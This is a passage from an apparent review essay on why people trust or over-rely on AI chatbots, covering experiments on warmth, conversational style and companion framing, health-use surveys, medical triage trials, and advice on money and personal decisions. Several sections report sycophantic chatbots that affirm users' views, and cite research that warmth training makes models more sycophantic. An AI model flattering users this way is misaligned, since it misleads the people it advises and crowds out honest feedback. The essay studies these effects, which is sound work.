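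Some users seem to judge chatbots this way. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were confident even when their accuracy was low. Several thought the chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

An experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows which faults people notice. The researchers gave 604 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictitious language model. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of the responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that diving was possible and then that the authorities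 had banned it.

Participants gave the same answer as the model 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% of the time when it was not. They agreed with it more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), perhaps because they already held mistaken beliefs about some of the questions, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Unlike clumsy writing, a contradiction means that at least one claim must be false, so people had some reason to be suspicious. But the researchers had made the self-contradictory responses right as often as the others, so consistency did not help people identify the correct answer. A smooth response that was entirely false contained no visible sign that it was wrong.

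### Conversation and scepticism about machines

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people trust false information. The 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a prepared set and received an answer containing misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

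The researchers randomly varied two features of the assistant. Its style was either more or less conversational, and it offered one of four arrangements for checking the answer:

- no way to check
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that checked the answer, which people had to click to continue
- the same kind of button, which people could click if they wanted to

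People trusted an assistant more if it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this using the *negative machine heuristic*, their term for the rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to apply this rule, and so less sceptical.

The rule is a strange defence against medical misinformation, because whether a machine can detect emotions has almost nothing to do with whether ginger cures cancer. Someone who doubts an answer on those grounds would doubt a correct one too. Every answer in the experiment contained misinformation, so the experiment can't show whether conversation made people worse at telling true from false (lower sensitivity), readier to believe everything (a shift in bias) or both. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Anderl and colleagues which suggests that conversation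 can lower sensitivity. People found information more credible, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies, when it was presented in a conversation rather than in static text.

The warning icon alone did not reduce trust, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an article from Penn State University, where Sundar works. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so requiring the click is a fairer test of the effect of checking.

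### Warmth and personalisation

People can trust a friendly adviser more than one who gives better advice. *The Decision to Verify* cites a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse. Two 2026 experiments, both by the same three researchers, examined how warmth affects people's decisions.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to approve or reject a budget for a fictional city. As experts had recommended, the budget set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier, which would leave less for other public services. Participants also rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked with a chatbot that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

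The chatbot used the same arguments with every participant. It added praise and emojis for some, explained the arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies for others, did both for a third group, and gave the rest the arguments alone.

The plain version was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or personalisation alone reduced the shift in confidence away from the experts by about 7 points. The version with both was not significantly less persuasive than the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain chatbot may have seemed cold but competent, which suits a decision about flood risk, and that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade. They did not test these explanations. Warmth and personalisation also made the answers easier to read, so reading ease evidently did not guarantee persuasion.

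These differences in confidence did not carry over to decisions. Across the groups, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, or 54% to 60% of those who had first approved it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

In this experiment, warmth had no detectable effect on trust or reliance. People who considered the chatbot more competent were somewhat more likely to follow it, but the association was weak, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have rated the chatbot highly because they had just followed it.

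People who said they were more familiar with AI trusted the chatbot's competence less but followed it more. Emotional trust, the kind closest to comfort, did not significantly predict decisions. Among people who thought the chatbot was equally competent, those with more emotional trust moved less towards its assessment of the experts.

Switching to the chatbot's side was not necessarily overreliance, because the researchers designed the problem to have no correct answer. The study also had no group that read the same arguments without a chatbot. Some participants may have changed their minds because the arguments were persuasive to them, and might have done so after reading them in a newspaper.

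In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Some participants saw a neutral version, while others saw the same answer with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

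People were more likely to agree with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. The estimated effect would raise a person's chance of agreeing from 50% to about 67%. The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right (from 50% to about 66%), although this result fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more willing to accept any answer, which would reduce underreliance as well as increase overreliance.

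Warmth had no detectable effect on accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so a participant could switch from one wrong answer to the chatbot's wrong answer, agreeing with it more without becoming less accurate. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest loss of accuracy.

Warmth also did not detectably change whether people checked the answers, which seemed to depend mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to visit these sites. The researchers treated trust as a general attitude and did not measure whether the warm version changed it.

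Both experiments compared a friendlier chatbot with a neutral one that participants already rated above the midpoint for warmth (4.5 and 4.8 on a seven-point scale). Neither tested a curt chatbot, which might have lost more trust or seemed more competent.

### Chatbots as companions

Developers and the media can also encourage social ease by describing chatbots as companions. Chen and colleagues tested this with 470 people, who watched either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as intention or memory.

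The companion video led people to rate the models higher on cognitive capacities (an average of 5.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.5 in the other groups combined) and emotional capacities (2.2 against 1.6). It did not make people trust the models' output more. Average trust was 4.3 after the companion video and 4.8 after the tool video, with the other two groups in between. People can evidently believe that a model has more of a mind without believing that it is a better source of information.

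The videos made little difference to reliance. In the experiment with 604 people, each group watched one of the same videos, or none, before answering the questions, and every group agreed with the model 74% to 77% of the time. The tool and companion videos therefore led to different levels of trust but similar levels of reliance, although the researchers measured the two in different people, nine months apart. The machine video's one effect was to make people less willing than the other groups to accept responses that contradicted themselves, which they accepted 57% of the time.

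*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people discussed personal problems with a chatbot. A sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, while a neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides. Both versions had the same instructions on tone, so the study compared agreement with neutrality rather than a friendly manner with an unfriendly one.

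In one study, 592 people had a single conversation with an AI chatbot and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used a sycophantic version of the chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers measured only expectations, so real conversations might have gone well.

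A longer study randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of several chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations with it over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. They did not spend less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap between those two ratings was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for users of the neutral version.

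Many people like this kind of ease. When 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI, 54.6% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

These effects could matter for reliance because friends and relatives give feedback. A user's sister, for example, may remember how the last quarrel started and point out what the chatbot has missed. If talking to her comes to seem like hard work, the user may lose the person most likely to notice bad advice. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether this happens. Three weeks of use did not change how much time people spent with others, so any such loss would probably be gradual or come from changes in what they talk about.

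### An argument about why chatbots feel safe

A working paper from the University of Michigan by Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tries to explain why using generative AI feels safe when it is still risky. Its argument rests on roughly six premises:

1. People apply social rules to machines, especially ones they use often, and may judge a chatbot as they would judge a person.
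2. Trust between people depends heavily on closeness and social norms. People often trust strangers because withholding trust would feel like an insult.
3. People also expect computers to be objective, which gives a chatbot's answers extra authority.
4. Fluent text lacks familiar warning signs, such as incoherence and poor arguments, and may include reassuring details and citations.
5. Much of what people use to judge a human expert is missing or hidden, including a record of past performance, professional standards and a reputation among clients.
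6. A good human expert can say when they are unsure, but a model may present an invention as fact and repeat it when questioned.

The first four premises are reasons a chatbot might feel safe, and the last two are reasons users may not discover that it isn't. Carson and colleagues conclude that people should approach generative AI with "hopeful skepticism", using it but checking its answers when the stakes are high.

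Liao and Sundar's experiment supports the idea that people treat a conversational chatbot less like a machine. This is hard to reconcile with the premise about objectivity, because if conversation makes people forget that they are dealing with a machine, it should also weaken their belief that the answers are objective. Perhaps users combine favourable stereotypes of people and of machines, and see the chatbot as both understanding and impartial, but the experiment does not show whether they do.

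In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people responded to contradictions but hardly at all to whether an answer was right, which is good support for the premise about warning signs. The claim that withholding trust feels insulting is more doubtful for chatbots, because it comes from research on trust between strangers, and many users may not mind being rude to software.

The evidence on risk is dated. Carson and colleagues cite 2023 figures in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored below 80% in every category of a factual test, and newer models are far more capable. Developers and outside evaluators also publish many more test results now, which partly addresses the complaint about missing track records. But users can't infer much about a chatbot's advice on medicines from a high score in mathematics. As errors become rarer, users may also get less practice at spotting them.

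It is also unclear whether most people feel safe. Carson and colleagues cite a survey in which most respondents were wary of AI. People who say they are wary of AI in general may still relax when a particular chatbot is helping them, but a survey of general attitudes can't show whether they do.

### When comfort gets people to ask for help

Some people would not seek help if getting it were uncomfortable. They may be ashamed of a symptom, afraid of being judged or used to doctors who don't listen. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults used chatbots for personal support. Many young people said it was easier to discuss mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist, and without a chatbot, some of them might not discuss it with anyone.

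Whether comfort helps such people overall depends on how many more of them ask and how much less accurate the answers are. Suppose that of 100 people with an embarrassing symptom, 60 would ask a curt chatbot about it and 90 would ask a warm one.

| Chatbot | People who ask | Get right advice | Get wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt, 95% right | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Warm, 70% right | 90 | 63 | 27 |
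| Warm, 90% right | 90 | 81 | 9 |

If the warm chatbot is right 70% of the time, it gives right advice to 6 more people than the curt one and wrong advice to 24 more. It does more good overall only if wrong advice does less than a quarter as much harm as right advice does good. If the warm chatbot is right 90% of the time, it gives right advice to 24 more people and wrong advice to 6 more, so it does more good overall as long as wrong advice does less than four times as much harm as right advice does good.

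The case for comfort is therefore strong when warmth does little to reduce accuracy. Developers may not always be able to achieve this. Yazan and colleagues cite research showing that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. But a chatbot can be kind without agreeing with everything, as the neutral version in Ibrahim and colleagues' study was meant to be.

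If someone is too embarrassed to show a doctor a lump, a chatbot that doesn't judge them may be a good place to start. But their ease in talking to it is no reason to believe it if it tells them the lump is harmless. People who have nobody else to ask are also the least likely to find out that the chatbot was wrong.

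## Willingness to rely on AI for important decisions

If a person reads in a chatbot's answer that a lump is harmless and so doesn't see a doctor, they have relied on AI for an important decision. A decision can be important because a mistake could do great harm, be hard to undo, or take a long time to show.

| Decision | Harm from a mistake | Can the user undo it? | When the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
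| Which film to watch | Slight | Yes | Within the hour |
| Which court cases to cite | Serious | Partly | Within weeks, if the other side looks them up |
| Whether to wait a day with a sudden, severe headache | Possibly fatal | No | Within hours |
| Which fund to put a pension in | Large | Only for the years that remain | After decades, if ever |
| Whether to leave a partner | Large | Sometimes | Perhaps never |

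The last column matters most for calibration because it determines how soon users get feedback. Someone who asks for film recommendations every week soon learns how good they are, but the same person may choose a pension fund only once or twice in their life, so they have little chance to learn how good the advice is.

Being "willing to rely" on AI can also mean that people say they would rely on it, that they consult it, or that they act on its advice. A man who tells a pollster he would never trust a chatbot with his health might still ask one about his chest pain. If he then calls an ambulance although the chatbot told him to rest, he has consulted it but not relied on it. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found survey evidence that people were very willing to use chatbots for self-diagnosis. It also found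 experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Both results come largely from what people said they would do.

### How many people consult chatbots about their health

Some of the best survey evidence is about health, much of it from the United States, and the figures depend heavily on the question asked. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, found that 20% of American adults in February 2026 said they ever used chatbots to get medical advice (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In June, 34% said they used chatbots for health (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

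Health use probably did not grow that fast. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use of any kind rose only from 49% to 51% between the two surveys. In February, Pew listed medical advice as one item among other uses. In June, it asked about eight specific health reasons, such as understanding lab results, and counted everyone who gave at least one. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test may not think of that as getting medical advice.

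Other surveys worded their questions differently. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reported on an earlier Pew survey, and the health policy organisation KFF (2026) ran two polls.

| Survey | What people said they did | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2025 | Got health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Ever used chatbots to get medical advice | 20% |
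| KFF, February–March 2026 | Sought health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, May 2026 | Used AI for health information or advice at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Ever used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

The safest evidence of growth comes from similar questions asked at different times. KFF found that monthly use of AI for health rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. Pew's figure for chatbot use of any kind also rose, from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, but the wording changed. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, which would include people who had tried one and stopped. If anything, that wording should have raised the 2024 figure, so the real increase may be larger.

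These figures count people who consulted a chatbot, whether or not they followed its advice. KFF's first poll gives a rough idea of what they did next. About 29% of adults had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, and 58% of those later followed up with a doctor or other provider. So out of every 100 adults, about 17 asked AI and followed up, and 12 asked and did not. Some of those 12 may have relied on a chatbot's reassurance, while others may have had a minor illness that cleared up on its own.

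Some evidence suggests that people act on advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. Those participants did not follow advice blindly, but well-argued advice can still be wrong.

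### Why distrust and heavy use coexist

Americans are more pessimistic than optimistic about AI, even as they use it more. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 stood out for their use of AI but were also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting a negative effect.

Part of the explanation is that national averages mix users with non-users. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. In KFF's first poll, 69% of people who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Only 29% of adults had asked, so the share of all adults who trusted it was about a third.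 The polls can't show whether trust led people to use AI or use led them to trust it.

A fifth of the people who were mainly concerned about AI still used it for health. Their concern and their use may be consistent, since a woman can believe that AI will put many people out of work and also that it can explain her cholesterol results.

Some people lack access to a better source. In KFF's poll, 19% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the second reason. For people in this position, the alternative to a chatbot's advice may be no advice, so they can reasonably rely on a source they trust less than a doctor.

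Many users also seem to turn to AI for reasons other than accuracy. In the same poll, 65% of users said a major reason for asking AI was to get information quickly, while 18% said a major reason was that it is as reliable as a health care provider. Healthcare Dive reported from Pew's October survey that only 18% rated chatbots as extremely or very accurate on health, though nearly half found them very convenient. Yet in June, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of chatbot health users called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. The two surveys were eight months apart and defined users differently, so the 18% and 47% figures are only roughly comparable. Still, many people apparently find chatbots helpful on health without thinking them especially accurate.

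Users' comfort is mixed too. In KFF's first poll, 36% of users said a major reason for asking AI was that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately. But only 29% of the health users in Pew's June survey felt extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, and 26% felt little or no comfort. Some users have what was earlier called social ease, but lack peace of mind. Even so, 41% of the users in KFF's poll had uploaded personal medical information such as test results, and 65% of those who had were concerned about its privacy. They worry about where the data will go, which doesn't affect whether the chatbot reads the test results correctly.

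### A trial of medical advice from chatbots

Surveys can't show whether people who use a chatbot make better decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone becomes ill and must decide what to do. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

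The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant searching the internet or relying on what they knew. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

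| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and did about equally well at choosing what to do. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

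The models almost always named a relevant condition, but on average they chose the best course of action only 56% of the time. Their advantage over users was much smaller on this decision, the one that matters most to a patient, and Llama 3's lead was not statistically significant. Someone who pasted in the whole scenario and followed the model's advice exactly would still often have done the wrong thing.

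Much of the models' knowledge went unused because of what participants told or asked them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

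Participants were also poor at telling which of the models' suggestions were correct (in signal detection terms, their sensitivity was very low). The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

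The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Better calibrated trust would not have solved all of this. If a user forgets to mention an important symptom, the advice will be worse however sensibly they weigh it. A model can therefore be far less reliable with a particular user than its test results suggest. Bean and colleagues found cases in which a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the relevant conditions, while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. Tests with simulated patients did not reveal the problem either, because the simulated patients got better results than real people did.

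Many users still feel able to judge what chatbots tell them about health. In KFF's second poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true from false health information from AI, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or not at all. This confidence resembles felt control because it is a belief about how many errors one would catch. KFF did not test whether the confidence was justified, and Bean's results give some reason to doubt that it was.

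The trial used imaginary patients, which may have affected the results. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), said that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone with a real headache knows when it began and how it feels, and has a strong reason to describe it fully, but may be too frightened or in too much pain to do so.

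### Results with newer models

All three models in the trial are now old. OpenAI told The Star that the models behind ChatGPT are now significantly better at health questions. It also said it has withdrawn the model Bean's team tested. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's researchers replied that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

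*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The study presented 60 cases written by clinicians in 16 variations each, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but in 52% of the emergency cases it recommended care that was not urgent enough. For example, it advised people with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to be seen within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

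The AI's recommendations in borderline cases were also much more likely to change when a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care. The estimated odds of a change were 11.7 times as high, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 36.6. Real patients often repeat such remarks, and may have been the first to play down their own symptoms.

No patients took part, so this study tested how reliable the AI was, not whether people would rely on it. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests also affects how many failures they find. A new trial with members of the public and current models would be more informative than either. Better models might ask for some of the information that Bean's participants left out, but they would not necessarily make people better at telling the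 models' good suggestions from their bad ones.

Doctors have trouble with this too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians whose work involved assessing skin problems made 736 paired decisions with help from a language model. The researchers did not warn them that some of its answers or citations were wrong. Unlike Bean's participants, the physicians were more accurate overall with the model's help, but it also led them into false reliance. The model was right on about 86% of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample, so a physician who followed its answers would usually have been right.

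### Money and law

Financial mistakes can take much longer to show than medical ones. Suppose a saver asks a chatbot where to put 20,000 for 30 years. It recommends a fund that grows by 4% a year after fees, when an equivalent fund with lower fees would have grown by 5%. She ends up with about 65,000 instead of 86,000. Her savings have more than tripled, so she may remember the advice as good.

When results are hard to judge, people may judge an adviser by manner instead, as participants did with the extroverted financial adviser in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment.

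Other people are generally less likely to check a chatbot's advice when it tells the user to do nothing than when it tells the user to act. The lawyers in Mata v. Avianca submitted invented cases to a court, where other people had a reason to look them up. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she has no claim to her deposit, she may drop the matter, and no judge or opponent will correct the mistake. A chatbot's assurance that a lump is harmless is also less likely to be checked.

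### Personal questions without a right answer

People also ask chatbots whether to leave a job or a partner, questions that may have no correct answer to check. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people ask such questions. They distinguished *oracle* use, in which the user asks the model to supply a judgement or decision, from use in which the model helps users reach their own.

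| What the user is doing | Oracle use | Other use |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding themselves or others | Asks whether a text means that a friend is upset | Asks for several ways to read the text |
| Judging what is right or fair | Asks whether a manager's criticism was unfair | Asks what might make the criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing what to do | Asks what their fitness goals should be | Asks for ways to work out some goals |
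| Writing to someone | Asks for an email requesting an extension | Asks for a shorter version of their own email |

Fifty-two Americans let the researchers analyse their chat histories, totalling 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. A language model sorted the messages by type. The share of oracle messages rose steadily over the period, and the most common personal request was for the model to make or approve a decision.

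Before seeing the results, participants ranked how often they used AI in each way, and only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most common use. On average, they ranked asking for a decision fourth, although it was actually first. Afterwards, 35 expressed surprise, and 19 said they intended to rely on AI less for decisions.

The researchers recruited only committed users, who had more than 50 past conversations and regularly used a chatbot for personal matters. The study measured deference in how these users consulted AI, but it is unclear how often they acted on the answers. Someone who asks whether a text sounds upset may ignore the reply, and a student who asks for an email requesting an extension gives up little control over their life.

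Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 520 people who were unsure about a work or relationship decision. Some discussed it with an AI model from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro), knowing it was an AI. The rest talked to one of the same models playing a person and believed it was another participant. Oracle messages made up 20.0% of the messages people sent when they knew they were talking to an AI, and 11.1% when they thought they were talking to a person.

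The researchers attribute this partly to people's expectations of AI, though the models may also have written differently when pretending to be human. People may also find it odd to ask a stranger, but not a machine, to run their life. Among people who knew they were talking to AI, those who had earlier described AI more warmly were more likely to send an oracle message. This fits the idea that feeling socially at ease encourages people to hand over decisions, but people who like handing over decisions may instead come to think warmly of AI.

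A chatbot that takes sides also seems to encourage oracle use. The researchers reanalysed conversations from the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Oracle messages made up 5.4% of the total with the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% with one that challenged users and 4.4% with the balanced one. Flattery can't fully explain this, because the chatbot that challenged users had the same effect.

Calibrated trust is hard to define for such questions, because reliability means being right and there may be no right answer. Waiting to see how things turn out doesn't show on its own whether the advice helped. If 70 of every 100 people whom a chatbot tells to quit their jobs are glad a year later that they did, the chatbot might look 70% reliable, but its advice made no difference if 70 of every 100 similar people who stayed are also glad. People can't make this comparison themselves, because each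 sees only the life they chose.

A better approach is to separate out the parts of the question that have answers. Someone thinking of quitting her job can ask a chatbot how long her savings would last and how long people in her field usually take to find work. The chatbot can be right or wrong about these, so her trust in it can be well or badly calibrated. She still has to decide how much she values security compared with freedom, and the chatbot has no track record on that for her to go by.

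If trust is always relative to a contract, as Jacovi and colleagues propose, a user could trust a chatbot to set out the considerations fairly without trusting it to choose for them. Users can partly test its fairness by describing a quarrel again from their partner's side, since Naveed and Fain found that a chatbot may clear both parties of blame. A chatbot that passes could still be biased in some consistent way, but users would know that it was not just taking their side.

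Many people may not want help developing their own interpretation at the time it is offered. When Cheng and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of responses, participants preferred the ones that gave them a verdict, but chose the others when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

### Whether people check more when more is at stake

People have good reason to check important answers more carefully, because the same effort can prevent more harm. Some evidence suggests that they do. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, the students who used an agent most wanted it to ask first when it was about to email a professor. In a PBS report, an assistant principal described relying on chatbots when an ailment seems minor. And in KFF's first poll, more than half of those who asked AI about their physical health went on to see a professional.

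That last figure is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, because it combines serious and minor symptoms. Suppose 40 of every 100 users have serious symptoms and 60 have minor ones. If 36 of the 40 and 22 of the 60 see a doctor, 58% follow up overall, and people are taking far more care over serious symptoms. The total would also be 58% if both groups saw a doctor at the same rate. Some people who follow up are also not checking the chatbot's advice. They already had an appointment, or they went because the chatbot told them to, which is reliance.

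People's stated willingness to use a chatbot for a task doesn't depend very closely on the stakes. In *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT*, a survey about health, 59.1% of respondents said they were likely to use ChatGPT for information about medicines, compared with 29.9% for diagnosing themselves. Yet a mistake about medicines can be just as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis. People may think of asking about medicines as looking something up, and of diagnosis as a doctor's job.

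Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 online workers what they did with health information from various sources. Only 63 had used chatbots for it. Of those, 12 said they had cross-checked the information and 30 said they had followed the advice, so at least 18 followed advice without cross-checking it and at least 21 did neither. Participants were less likely to follow chatbots than search engines, health websites, forums or social media. They were also less likely to cross-check chatbots, so following them less often may not reflect caution. With so few chatbot users, the share who cross-check could easily be anywhere from 11% to 30%. Chatbots have also improved since the survey, and the published summary does not separate serious questions from trivial ones.

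High stakes can even make people rely on AI more. One person who shared their chat history with Cheng and colleagues said they tended to let AI decide when they were stressed or facing big decisions, and worked things out themselves once life returned to normal. This is only one person's account, but someone might understandably want to share the burden of a frightening choice.

None of these studies randomly varied how much was at stake. Experiments that pay people for accurate answers come closer to the conditions of an important decision, but a small bonus matters much less than a person's own health.

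Another problem with symptoms is that people often don't know how much is at stake until they ask. The assistant principal uses chatbots to decide whether an ailment needs a doctor's appointment, so their answers may affect whether she thinks it is minor. If ChatGPT Health tells someone with a diabetic emergency to seek care in the next day or two, they may conclude that there is no hurry and have less reason to check the advice in time.

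## Why trust fails to follow reliability

Suppose a man with chest pain follows a chatbot's advice to rest, and by morning the pain has gone. He will probably remember the advice as good, even if a doctor would have sent him to hospital at once. This one experience is very little evidence of how reliable the chatbot is, though he may give it a lot of weight.

To learn how reliable a system is, users need to see its errors. They need to notice an error while they still remember what the system told them and can still act differently. They also need to be able to attribute the error to the system rather than to bad luck or a mistake of their own.

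### Learning from errors

A lawyer who expects a chatbot to be right 8 times in 10 is like someone who has already seen it give eight right answers and two wrong ones. Statisticians write this expectation as a Beta(8,2) distribution. Each right answer she sees adds one to the first number, and each wrong answer adds one to the second. Her estimate of the chatbot's reliability is the first number divided by the sum of both.

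The chatbot then gets four answers in a row wrong.

| What she makes of the four answers | Right | Wrong | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| She notices that all four are wrong | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| She never finds out either way, and doesn't count them | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| She assumes that all four are right | 12 | 2 | 86% |

The chatbot performed equally badly in all three cases, but the user's trust fell in one, stayed the same in another and rose in the third.

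Users who notice only some of a chatbot's errors can still trust it too much and have trouble telling it from a more reliable one. If a user notices a quarter of the errors and counts the rest as right answers, a chatbot that is right 60% of the time seems right 90% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time seems right almost 99% of the time. The real difference of 35 points looks like about 9, because the apparent difference shrinks in proportion to the share of errors the user misses.

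People often struggle to learn how reliable a chatbot is on the questions they most want help with. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting errors. The results of following a chatbot's advice on an important decision may also come years later or never. Even when they come quickly, the cause may be unclear. For example, a job application may fail because of the chatbot's letter, the applicant's experience or a stronger rival.

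Some errors are obvious even to people who don't know the right answer. If an adviser dates the US constitution to 1450, most people will doubt the next date too. Jones and colleagues cite older experiments in which people learned which human advisers to trust without ever seeing the right answers, and they expected the same with chatbots.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test this. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. The questions were so hard that people in the first two experiments got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

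Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. As feedback, some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

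| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question they were least sure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. Question they were least sure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Question they were surest of, and had right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3. Question they were surest of, and had right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
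| 4. Question they were fairly sure of, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4. Question they were fairly sure of, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

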